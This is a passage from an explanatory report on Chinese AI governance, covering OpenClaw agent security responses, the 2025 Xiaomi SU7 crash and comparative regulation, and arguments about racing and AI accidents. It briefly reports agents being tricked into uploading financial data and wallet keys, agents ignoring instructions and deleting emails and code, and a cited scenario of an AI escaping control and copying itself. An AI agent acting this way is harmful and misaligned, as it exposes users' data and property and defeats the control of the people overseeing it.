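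Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that officials went further with government agencies and state companies, warning them not to install OpenClaw on work devices. The warning conflicted with the leadership's wish for state companies to use more AI, but a leak from a ministry or a power company could do far more harm than one from a hobbyist's laptop.

CNCERT's later guidelines told ordinary users to install OpenClaw only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, and never on an everyday work computer. They also advised against giving it administrator rights or sensitive personal data, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). This was good advice, but it ruled out much of what had attracted people to the software, such as having an agent handle their email, which requires letting it read their messages. The guidelines also came 16 days after Tencent's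 engineers began installing OpenClaw on the laptops people brought with them.

Cloud versions of OpenClaw reduced some of the danger by keeping the agent away from the user's own files. But engineers at ByteDance's cloud company, quoted by Caixin, warned that moving to the cloud was not enough without strict isolation and records of what the agent did.

### How much harm is documented?

Most of the evidence concerns weaknesses in the software. The police ministry's centre found that default settings left many installations reachable from any internet address without a password, and that OpenClaw could store access keys and chat records unencrypted. It also warned that agents might ignore instructions or delete data. These are serious faults, but the number of exposed installations does not show how many were broken into.

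Some OpenClaw users suffered harm. Gordon reports cases of misuse, in which attackers tricked agents into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and accidents, in which other agents deleted emails and code. Gordon does not give the number of cases, and mentions them when explaining why people in the West were more cautious, so they may not have happened in China. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) describes a backlash from Chinese "lobster victims" that pushed regulators to act.

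OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the broadest claim. It lists data leaks, fraud and attackers taking control of systems. It is weak evidence that harm was widespread, because software wrote the summary from news coverage and it gives no number of victims.

The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 released an assistant based on OpenClaw and accidentally included a private encryption key in the installation package. OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026) explains that attackers could have used the key to intercept and alter users' communications. It is unclear whether anyone did. Rushed releases seem to make this kind of error more likely, although careful companies leak keys too.

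CAICT found a related weakness when it ran laboratory tests on other Chinese agents in early 2026. These agents, which run on users' own devices, rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. That is roughly what one would expect from developers who had spent years preparing for official tests of what chatbots say.

### From alerts to standards

China had begun work on agent safety before the OpenClaw craze. In early February, 13 companies signed agent safety commitments through an industry alliance, and officials were already drafting a national standard. OpenClaw made the work more urgent. TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety group on 20 March and drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely, from installation to removal. It then published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's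 *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a national policy on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as part of AI Plus, with 19 recommended uses ranging from scientific research to public services. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a full translation. The agencies wanted developers to distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions an agent may make alone. In every case the user should keep the final say. A company might, for example, let its agent sort email freely, require approval before it sends a reply, and forbid it to sign contracts. The agencies left these boundaries to developers and later standards.

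They also divided agents by risk. In sensitive fields, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require filings, tests and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, regulators will rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. OpenClaw's most common jobs, such as answering email and managing documents, seem to belong in the second group, so it could face the lighter rules in ordinary use even though it alarmed the security agencies.

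A mandatory standard may close part of this gap. In July the national standards authority approved the drafting of basic security requirements for agents offered to the public. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) calls this standard the world's first mandatory national standard for agent security, and names China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and CNCERT as the lead drafters. The stated reason is that the danger has spread from what AI writes to what it does, including leaks, misuse of tools and actions the user did not intend. Officials plan to turn these concerns into testable requirements. Because the standard focuses on products and services for the public, it may do little about people who download and set up the original OpenClaw themselves.

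Other standards serve commerce as much as safety. Rules issued on 26 June give agents a common identity system so that they can identify one another. State television said the rules would also cut development costs and bring products to market sooner, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026).

### Compared with other governments

Gordon says that security concerns held back OpenClaw's popularity in the West, though the same software was available there. American and European authorities therefore faced a smaller rush of inexperienced users, so a slower response would not by itself show that they were less careful. The available evidence does not show whether they issued warnings before or after MIIT did, or whether any Western city paid companies to build on OpenClaw.

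Singapore is a firmer comparison. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) appeared on 28 May, 16 weeks after MIIT's first alert. Like Chinese officials, the agency praised agents' productivity benefits while warning of serious risks. It also pointed readers to a government case study on using OpenClaw responsibly. A government can evidently promote agents while warning about them without having China's political system or adoption targets.

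Geopolitechs describes a larger difference in how experts think about agents. Many American specialists worry that agents could escape their limits and acquire resources. Many Chinese specialists reply that people can always restrict an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down. The OpenClaw episode casts some doubt on this reply, because users could have set such limits but, according to the police ministry's centre, many installations lacked even a password.

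### Did the state correct the danger or help create it?

Different parts of the Chinese government responded to OpenClaw in different ways. The central security agencies acted quickly but mostly gave advice. MIIT issued its alert before most of the public had heard of OpenClaw, and CNCERT followed within four days of the Tencent queue. Outside government offices and state companies, nobody had to remove the software or change its settings, and the installation events continued.

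The subsidies probably did less to start the craze than their timing suggests. Longgang published its draft proposal two days after the queue, and most of the money was for start-ups rather than the people waiting with their laptops. Cloud companies looking for customers, cheap models and fear of unemployment explain the first wave better. The AI Plus targets may have encouraged the cloud companies, but they already had plenty of commercial reasons to act.

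Local governments are more open to blame for what they did next. Longgang proposed free installation a month after MIIT had described the risks, and free installation would have brought in more of the users least able to protect themselves. None of the reported offers made support conditional on following MIIT's advice. Such a condition would have been easy to add, and Haizhu later showed it was possible by requiring registration for its subsidies.

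## The 2025 Xiaomi crash and the rules on driver assistance

Chinese carmakers were eagerly promoting driver assistance when, on the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car using it hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in the eastern province of Anhui. The crash killed all three occupants, who were university students.

### Driver assistance and self-driving

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within the area or conditions it was built for.

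The SU7's system, Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), was Level 2. It could follow a route along a highway, change lanes and take ramps, so it could look like self-driving as long as nothing went wrong. Advertising made the two even harder to tell apart. *智驾警钟再被敲响* (2025) lists carmakers' slogans such as "zero takeovers" and "handle email on the way to work". China Daily reported that companies stated their systems' limits in manuals but not at product launches.

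Competition encouraged such claims. BYD, the market leader, promoted its system so aggressively that rivals hurried to match it, and highway assistance appeared in cars costing less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that engineers who worked on these systems avoided using them at night. The SU7's driver had assured her mother that the technology was proven.

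### The last 17 minutes

Xiaomi published a log of the crash on 1 April, which Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild alert for distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" warning; the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22° left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
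| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1° right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |
| 22:44:28 | Emergency call system activates |
| 22:44:39 | Call connects |
| About 23:00 | Emergency services arrive |

The obstacle warning therefore came two to four seconds before impact. At 116 km/h a car covers about 32 metres a second. If it brakes hard, losing 8 metres per second of speed every second, its stopping distance is:

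32.2² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 65 metres

A driver who takes one second to react needs about 97 metres to stop. KrASIA estimates that the barrier was 60 to 130 metres away when the warning sounded, so even a good driver might not have stopped in time. Harder braking would still have reduced the impact speed. The SU7 had earned the top rating in an insurance industry crash test at 64 km/h, but a car at 97 km/h carries 2.3 times as much energy.

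### What is known about the cause

Roadworks had closed the car's lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car, a standard SU7, had cameras and a radar but no lidar, a laser sensor that is better at spotting distant stationary objects. An industry insider told KrASIA that systems like the car's become much less reliable beyond 60 metres. Xiaomi's manual listed construction materials among the things the collision warning might miss.

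It is less clear why the car hit the barrier so fast. Xiaomi had said its automatic emergency braking could stop for stationary vehicles from 135 km/h, but that claim did not cover barriers. KrASIA's experts said the speed at impact suggests that the emergency brakes never engaged. Xiaomi had not addressed this by 2 April, according to *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash* (Huang, 2025). The families also wanted to know why the two people in front could not open their doors as the car burned. Passers-by broke a window and pulled out the passenger in the back, who did not survive. The SU7's electronic door handles can fail if a crash damages the battery, and a strong impact can jam the mechanical backup.

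All the timings come from Xiaomi, and the car's owner, whose fiancée was among the dead, doubted the company's account. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reports that Tongling set up a special investigation team. Nine months later, The Star's *China delays plans for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025) still relied on Xiaomi for the sequence of events. More is publicly known about a different crash, in Chengdu in October 2025. According to City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026), a forensic report found that the driver of an SU7 Ultra had reached 203 km/h and died from the fire rather than the impact.

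The strongest official evidence of a fault is a recall that the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) announced on 19 September 2025, under which Xiaomi would update the software of 116,887 standard SU7s. Yicai's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* explains that, with highway assistance on, some of the cars could fail to recognise, warn about or handle certain extreme situations. This defect closely fits the Tongling crash, but the recall does not prove that it caused the crash or show how much the driver's response contributed.

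### From a February notice to mandatory standards

Officials had begun tightening the rules before the crash. On 25 February 2025 MIIT and SAMR issued a notice on driver assistance and over-the-air updates, which change a car's software remotely. An annex forbade names and marketing that implied a car could drive itself. It also required cars to detect inattentive drivers. Companies had to file their updates and could not use one to hide a defect that called for a recall. However, the notice set no penalties of its own, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*.

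On 16 April, MIIT called in nearly 60 representatives, mostly from carmakers. Its public statement told companies only to test thoroughly, explain their systems' limits and avoid false advertising (SMM, *MIIT*, 2025). According to a transcript that an attendee confirmed to Reuters, MIIT gave more specific orders at the meeting, banning the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance (*China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads*, 2025). Carmakers also could no longer test features on customers' cars or send them updates without approval, according to media reports cited in ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025).

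The police had threatened stronger penalties two days earlier. Bloomberg's *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* (2025) reported that misleading advertisers could be fined five to ten times the cost of an advertisement, and that executives could face up to two years in prison.

Mandatory technical standards took longer.

| Subject | Takes effect |
|---|---|
| Level 2 driver assistance | 1 January 2027 |
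| Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving | 1 July 2027 |
| Automatic emergency braking in light vehicles | 1 January 2028 |

The Level 2 standard, which MIIT announced on 2 July 2026, covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-based systems. Testers will assess these systems on tracks and public roads and by reviewing company documents, according to Li (2026), in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*. MIIT had begun drafting in 2024, before the crash, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The dates for the other two standards come from AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4* and SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*.

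Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* describes an April 2026 draft that required cars to monitor drivers' hands and eyes continuously. The draft gave new models 13 months after the standard took effect to comply, and existing models 25 months. If the final text kept those periods, some cars already approved for sale would have until February 2029.

Regulators also became more cautious about Level 3. Nine carmakers had submitted plans to sell such cars, but in December 2025 MIIT approved only two, for taxi services on three stretches of highway each. The taxis could not change lanes under computer control. The Tongling crash had also prompted work on new rules for door handles, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025). AutoTechInsight's *Tesla, eight carmakers recall 4.27 million EVs in mainland China* reports that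 in August 2026 Tesla and eight other companies recalled 4.27 million electric cars, including 390,435 SU7s, over door-handle risks.

### Disclosure and censorship

Eleven months before the Tongling crash, an Aito M7 using driver assistance hit a road maintenance vehicle in Shanxi province at about 114 km/h. Aito said its automatic braking was designed for speeds up to 85 km/h. A woman who said her husband, brother and son had died posted videos pleading for an investigation, but her posts soon disappeared. A business news outlet's long inquiry also disappeared, according to The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024). National state media waited nine days, then published Aito's denial of responsibility.

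Engineers already knew that driver-assistance systems had trouble with stationary objects, but drivers were less likely to know. An open discussion of the Aito crash might have taught some drivers to take over before roadworks.

News of the Tongling crash spread widely, partly because Xiaomi and its founder, Lei Jun, are popular. Xiaomi gave its data to the police and published the log within three days, but Fortune (2025) noted that its statement gave no details of deaths or injuries. SU7 orders fell 55% in April, to about 36,000, according to Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025). In July, state television broadcast tests of 36 models from 20 brands. Slightly fewer than half could avoid a crash with trucks near a construction site at night.

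The publicity thus gave both companies and officials reasons to act. Censorship may have continued, however. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) still mentioned allegations that Chinese authorities had censored reports of deadly crashes.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla did not need official approval to put Autopilot, its Level 2 system, on American roads. US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and none of those standards governed Level 2 systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and press for recalls once cars are in use. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of NHTSA, investigates selected crashes and publishes its findings but cannot order changes.

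One of those investigations concerned a crash much like the one in Tongling. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, at about 71 mph (114 km/h), killing the driver. Nearly two years later, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that the driver, probably distracted by a game on his phone, had not reacted. It also criticised Tesla's monitoring of drivers and California's failure to repair a damaged crash cushion.

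This openness did not bring a quick correction. The NTSB had asked carmakers for better driver monitoring in 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida the year before. NHTSA opened a broad investigation only in August 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings through a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA said that misuse of Autopilot had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

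California was also slow to act on marketing. Gizmodo's *China Bans Autonomous Driving Claims From Car Marketing Following Crash* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of falsely portraying its cars as autonomous. A ruling against Tesla came in December 2025. MIIT restricted similar language across the whole car industry in one meeting, although carmakers had little chance to challenge the decision in public.

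### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran Level 4 robotaxis and did need permission. The DMV licensed its driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge passengers. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

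Cruise met the DMV the next day, but officials said they saw the video only up to the first stop. A law firm Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and in 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

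| | Xiaomi SU7 | Tesla Autopilot | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allowed the product | MIIT approved the car for sale | Tesla certified its own cars | Two California agencies |
| Who disclosed the main facts | Xiaomi | Federal investigators and Tesla | Cruise, incompletely at first, then the DMV |
| First official restriction | 18 days after the crash, on the whole industry | None before the recall | 22 days after the crash, on one company |
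| Recall | Just under six months after the crash | 28 months after the NHTSA investigation opened | About five weeks after the crash |
| Main change | Advertising limits, closer control of updates, new software | Stronger driver warnings | New software; end of the robotaxi business |

These cases do not suggest that China was consistently slower to correct faults. MIIT and the DMV could both act within weeks because companies needed their approval. The clearest American advantage was independent public investigation, although it did not speed up the remedy in Tesla's case.

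### Why crash counts cannot rank the countries

As with other AI incidents, the number of crashes depends on the amount of use as well as the crash rate, so a fair comparison needs crashes per kilometre of assisted driving. It also needs to account for road type, because highways usually have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets. Use of driver assistance in China is growing quickly, and 70% of new passenger cars sold there since the start of 2026 have it, according to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026).

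As of mid-2024, China had published no official statistics on crashes involving driver assistance. Since February 2025, carmakers have had to report such a crash to MIIT and SAMR within 48 hours, or 24 if someone is hurt or killed. They must also report the total distance driven with assistance on. The two agencies could use these reports to calculate a crash rate, but the reports do not go to the public. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report such crashes since June 2021 and first published the data a year later, but it does not require them to report how far Level 2 cars travel with assistance on.

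The definitions also differ. NHTSA counts a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, which would include the Tongling crash. The Chinese notice covers accidents "during the use" of driver assistance. A company could argue that this excludes a crash in which the driver took control a second or two before impact.

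## The argument that China's haste makes AI accidents more likely

People who consider Chinese AI especially accident-prone lack comparable crash rates, so they have argued mostly from history and politics. The best-known version of the argument is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS. They wrote that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China". Drexel and Caleb Withers repeated the argument in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which warns of an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China".

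The argument has four premises:

1. A country that is trying to catch up accepts more risk than the leader.
2. Haste reduces precaution.
3. Censorship and public optimism weaken the demand for safety.
4. Officials hide bad news, so small failures grow into large ones.

Ambition, haste and optimism would make accidents more frequent, and concealment would make each one worse. Drexel and Withers define a catastrophe as an event that needs the highest level of state response and whose effects the state at first mismanages or cannot manage. By this definition, the same accident could be a catastrophe in one country and a lesser emergency in another. China could therefore have more AI catastrophes than the United States even if its engineers were just as careful.

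The 2023 article's examples of automation and AI going wrong come from outside China. Automated trading briefly erased about a trillion dollars from the value of American shares in 2010. Drug researchers at an American company used AI to design 40,000 potential chemical weapons in under six hours. Russia's NotPetya cyberattack on Ukraine spread around the world in 2017. Drexel and Kelley conceded that China's AI drive had "not yet produced any crises" and that the United States, as the leader in the most advanced AI, ran a high risk of damaging failures itself. They singled out China because of its record with other technologies and policies.

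### 1. Does a challenger take more risks?

Many theorists worry that competition makes everyone less careful. Drexel and Kelley add that a challenger is usually much more willing to take risks than an established power. They quote Kai-Fu Lee, an AI expert and technology executive, who praised China's government for accepting risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

China's own regulation gives this argument some support. Singer and Sheehan link the country's 2023 chatbot rules, which were softer than planned, to a sense of having fallen behind. But China was still no less strict than the United States, which was ahead in AI. The Chinese rules let officials test public chatbots before launch, and the United States had no such requirement.

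The space race does not fit the premise well either. In January 1967, a fire killed three American astronauts in their Apollo capsule during a ground test. Three months later, a Soviet cosmonaut died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. Both countries lost crews while hurrying to reach the Moon, regardless of which was ahead at the time.

The American lead in AI should also mean that the most capable models, whose dangers are least understood, appear first in the United States. Drexel and Kelley reply that developers can copy or steal an advanced model, remove its safety features and combine it with other tools in ways its makers never foresaw. The spread of open-weight models has made this easier, and Chinese companies now release many of the best ones. But anyone can alter an open model, so the danger is not confined to China.

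If challengers are more reckless than leaders, China should become more careful as it catches up. Since early 2025 it has added controls, which fits this prediction, but it has also promoted AI harder than before.

### 2. Does haste reduce precaution?

Drexel and Kelley compare the 2030 goal with China's earlier attempts to force rapid change. Some of their examples are much better evidence about AI than others.

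| Example | Their account | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Rushed farm collectivisation and steelmaking led to a famine that killed about 30 million people | Shows what happens when nobody can challenge a bad target, but today's AI companies can abandon a product that fails |
| One-child policy, from 1979 | Forced abortions, infanticide and about 33 million more males than females | Slight, because the harm came from coercion rather than from an accident |
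| Rocket crash, 1996 | China hurried into commercial satellite launches, and a rocket hit a town, killing an unknown number of people | Closest, because engineers were developing a risky technology under commercial pressure |
| Belt and Road construction | Chinese-built power plants, housing and schools abroad are falling apart | Suggests weak quality control, though in a mature industry |

The later record of China's Long March rockets complicates the lesson of the crash. From late 1996 to 2009, they made more than 70 successful launches in a row. China's engineers evidently learned from the disaster, even though the public heard very little about it.

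A more recent example is the birth of gene-edited babies, which the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018. He had altered human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. He probably failed, and may have made them more vulnerable to influenza and other diseases. Drexel and Kelley say he expected praise in China and at first received it, until foreign outrage made the government turn against him. But he had worked in secret, which suggests he did not think the authorities would approve. More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly condemned the experiment, and a court sent him to prison for three years. The case shows that a small team can do something unacceptable before any regulator notices, which could happen with AI in any country. Drexel and Kelley also complain that later Chinese legislation left loopholes for similar experiments, a criticism that is more specific to China.

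Brian Tse, founder of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, argues in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Tse, 2025) that speed and precaution need not conflict, and that Chinese leaders regard safety as a condition of speed. He quotes Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver without control of the brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) reports that Ding said in the same remarks that AI could be either "Ali Baba's cave" or "Pandora's box".

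Besides speeches, Tse cites government action and research. By mid-2025 the national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and regulators had removed over 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years, and the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. This is good evidence that officials and researchers were paying attention, but weaker evidence of safety, since the 3,500 products had all reached the market before regulators removed them.

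Drexel and Kelley had already made part of this argument, writing that much of China's AI legislation aims only to keep companies obedient and competitive. In *Red Lines*, another CNAS paper, Remler (2026) calls the whole system "an instrument of political control" and points out that the official safety framework of 2025 lists "challenges to existing social order" as a risk. He attributes the most serious dangers of Chinese AI to the party-state that directs it rather than to haste, so those dangers would remain even if Chinese developers slowed down.

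Sheehan (2026) is more favourable in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, saying that China has introduced the world's most extensive AI rules without dramatically slowing innovation. Regulators built the registration and testing system to control information, then used the same tools for labelling, companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents, so the system can take on other tests. But Sheehan also says that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States. Tse is right that regulation need not prevent speed, but Drexel and Kelley still have a strong point about accidents because of the political bias of the filing tests.

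### 3. Do censorship and optimism weaken the demand for safety?

After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, state legislators were soon working on new safety rules. Drexel and Kelley contrast this with China, where they say censorship produces "disaster amnesia". Scandals over toxic toothpaste in 2007 and infant milk in 2008 reached the public, but Drexel and Kelley think the promised reforms had little effect. Publicity does not guarantee reform in the United States either, as the federal rail safety bill introduced after the Ohio derailment had not passed two years later.

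The argument's evidence of public optimism comes from Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022), a survey in which 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of American ones said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos asked about 1,000 people in each country in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. People who like AI in shopping apps also don't necessarily accept the risks of a far more capable system.

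The optimism may also have causes other than censorship. In India and all six Latin American countries surveyed, an average of at least 70% of respondents across 13 areas of life expected AI to make things better, much as in China. Most of those countries are democracies. Ipsos found that opinion differed mainly between richer and emerging economies.

In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says she is concerned about the causes of optimism, including a loose safety culture and the suppression of news about disasters, rather than optimism alone. This is a better argument than one based only on the survey, but it makes the survey less important.

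People who are optimistic about AI can also want it regulated. In *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at two leading universities in Beijing. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85% wanted the government to regulate it. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and supporting regulation is the politically safe answer in China, which may have inflated the result. But an American poll in 2022 found similar support, at 82%.

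The premise's claim about censorship has stronger evidence. Wang reports in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that censors removed articles warning that China could become an "AI island" and that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor who had criticised state surveillance, and suspended her account. China also lacks the independent unions, parents' groups and public-interest lawyers who put pressure on American AI companies. People may still complain about scams and job losses, but they cannot easily organise.

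Surveys taken under these conditions are hard to interpret. The magazine Asterisk suggests that enthusiasm and fear can look the same among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI may rush to learn it, as many OpenClaw users did.

Officials and experts can demand safety without public pressure. In the 2023 interview, Drexel said Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral. Two years later, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the founding of a national safety association a "pivotal moment". Yet experts still depend on officials to act, and the contrast between the Aito and Xiaomi crashes suggests that publicity makes officials more likely to do so.

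### 4. Do officials let small failures grow?

Chinese officials who report bad news risk their careers, so they often suppress it until the problem is too large to hide, according to Drexel and Kelley. In the 1990s local officials concealed evidence that contaminated blood was spreading HIV. At least a million people contracted the virus, and many of those officials were later promoted. The government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months. SARS infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774.

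China spent $850 million on a system to prevent another such cover-up. Even so, the government did not acknowledge that Covid-19 could spread between people until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in Wuhan in December 2019. Seven million people had left the city by then. Authorities also detained or harassed doctors and journalists who tried to warn the public.

This is the best-supported premise, because the same failure happened again after an expensive attempt to fix it. How far it applies to AI depends on the kind of accident. If an AI system misdirected ambulances in one city, news of it would pass through the same kind of local officials, some of whom might have subsidised the product. A fault in an open-weight model would be much harder to conceal, because foreign users would encounter it too.

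A laboratory accident could be the most dangerous kind to hide. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI system escapes its creators' control, gathers resources and copies itself. The company's staff might be the only people who knew, and a delay of hours in reporting it could matter. The paper cites signs that Chinese authorities are seriously considering such catastrophes, but a written emergency plan helps only if someone reports the accident.

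Companies in democracies also conceal bad news, as Cruise did in California, though the regulator there found out within weeks. China's crash-reporting rule for carmakers makes it harder for them to deceive the government, but the government can still withhold the figures from the public.

Concealment also makes the argument hard to test. If censors are as effective as Drexel and Kelley believe, a lack of reported AI accidents in China is poor evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of danger either.

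### China's record in other industries

Plane crashes are much harder to hide. Chinese airlines had no fatal passenger crash between August 2010, when 44 people died at Yichun, and March 2022, when a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed, killing all 132 people on board. Annual passenger numbers more than doubled between 2010 and 2019, so rapid growth did not lead to frequent crashes. But secrecy persisted, and three years after the 2022 crash investigators had not published a final report.

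The Boeing 737 Max is a prominent American case of haste in aviation. Boeing developed it under pressure to compete with Airbus, and its flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did.

Drexel and Kelley's main analogy is with nuclear power. They blame the 1986 Chernobyl disaster on a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and the Soviet authorities' mishandling of the crisis. From this and Covid-19 they conclude that the worst risks come from authoritarian states. But the only other nuclear accident with the highest international rating happened in democratic Japan, at Fukushima in 2011. China responded by suspending approvals for new plants and inspecting existing ones, although it wanted nuclear power to grow quickly. Its operators have reported no major accident at a nuclear power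 plant. Chatham House (2026) notes that Chernobyl led to agreement on international nuclear safety norms, so secretive states can also contribute to reform after a disaster.

Railways offer evidence for both sides. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and officials buried some of the wreckage. The government's investigation blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor safety management. Drexel and Kelley think the reforms that followed achieved little. But China cut train speeds and paused approvals for new lines. It had no comparable high-speed collision in the next ten years, while the network grew several times over.

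Accidents at factories and warehouses support their argument better. In 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 173 people. The company had stored dangerous goods illegally close to homes, and officials had let it operate. But heavy industry's safety record has also improved. Officially reported deaths in coal mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year by 2020, though mine owners can hide deaths more easily than airlines can.

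China seems to prevent accidents best where a strong national regulator supervises a few large operators, and worst where many small companies deal with local officials who want growth. AI has some of both, since a handful of companies train the frontier models while thousands of others build products on them, often with local subsidies.

### A model of a race between two teams

The most formal account of how competition affects AI safety does not distinguish between countries. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. It uses these variables:

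- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

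Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning and expects a value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51% and its expected value to about 0.403. The other team has the same reason to cut its own safety. They stop at 0.5, where any further cut would add more danger than it was worth. In general, when teams don't know their capabilities:

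*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 50%. If both had kept complete safety, each team's expected value would have been 0.50 instead of 0.25.

The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster in other cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
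|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, lower enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability matters more (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

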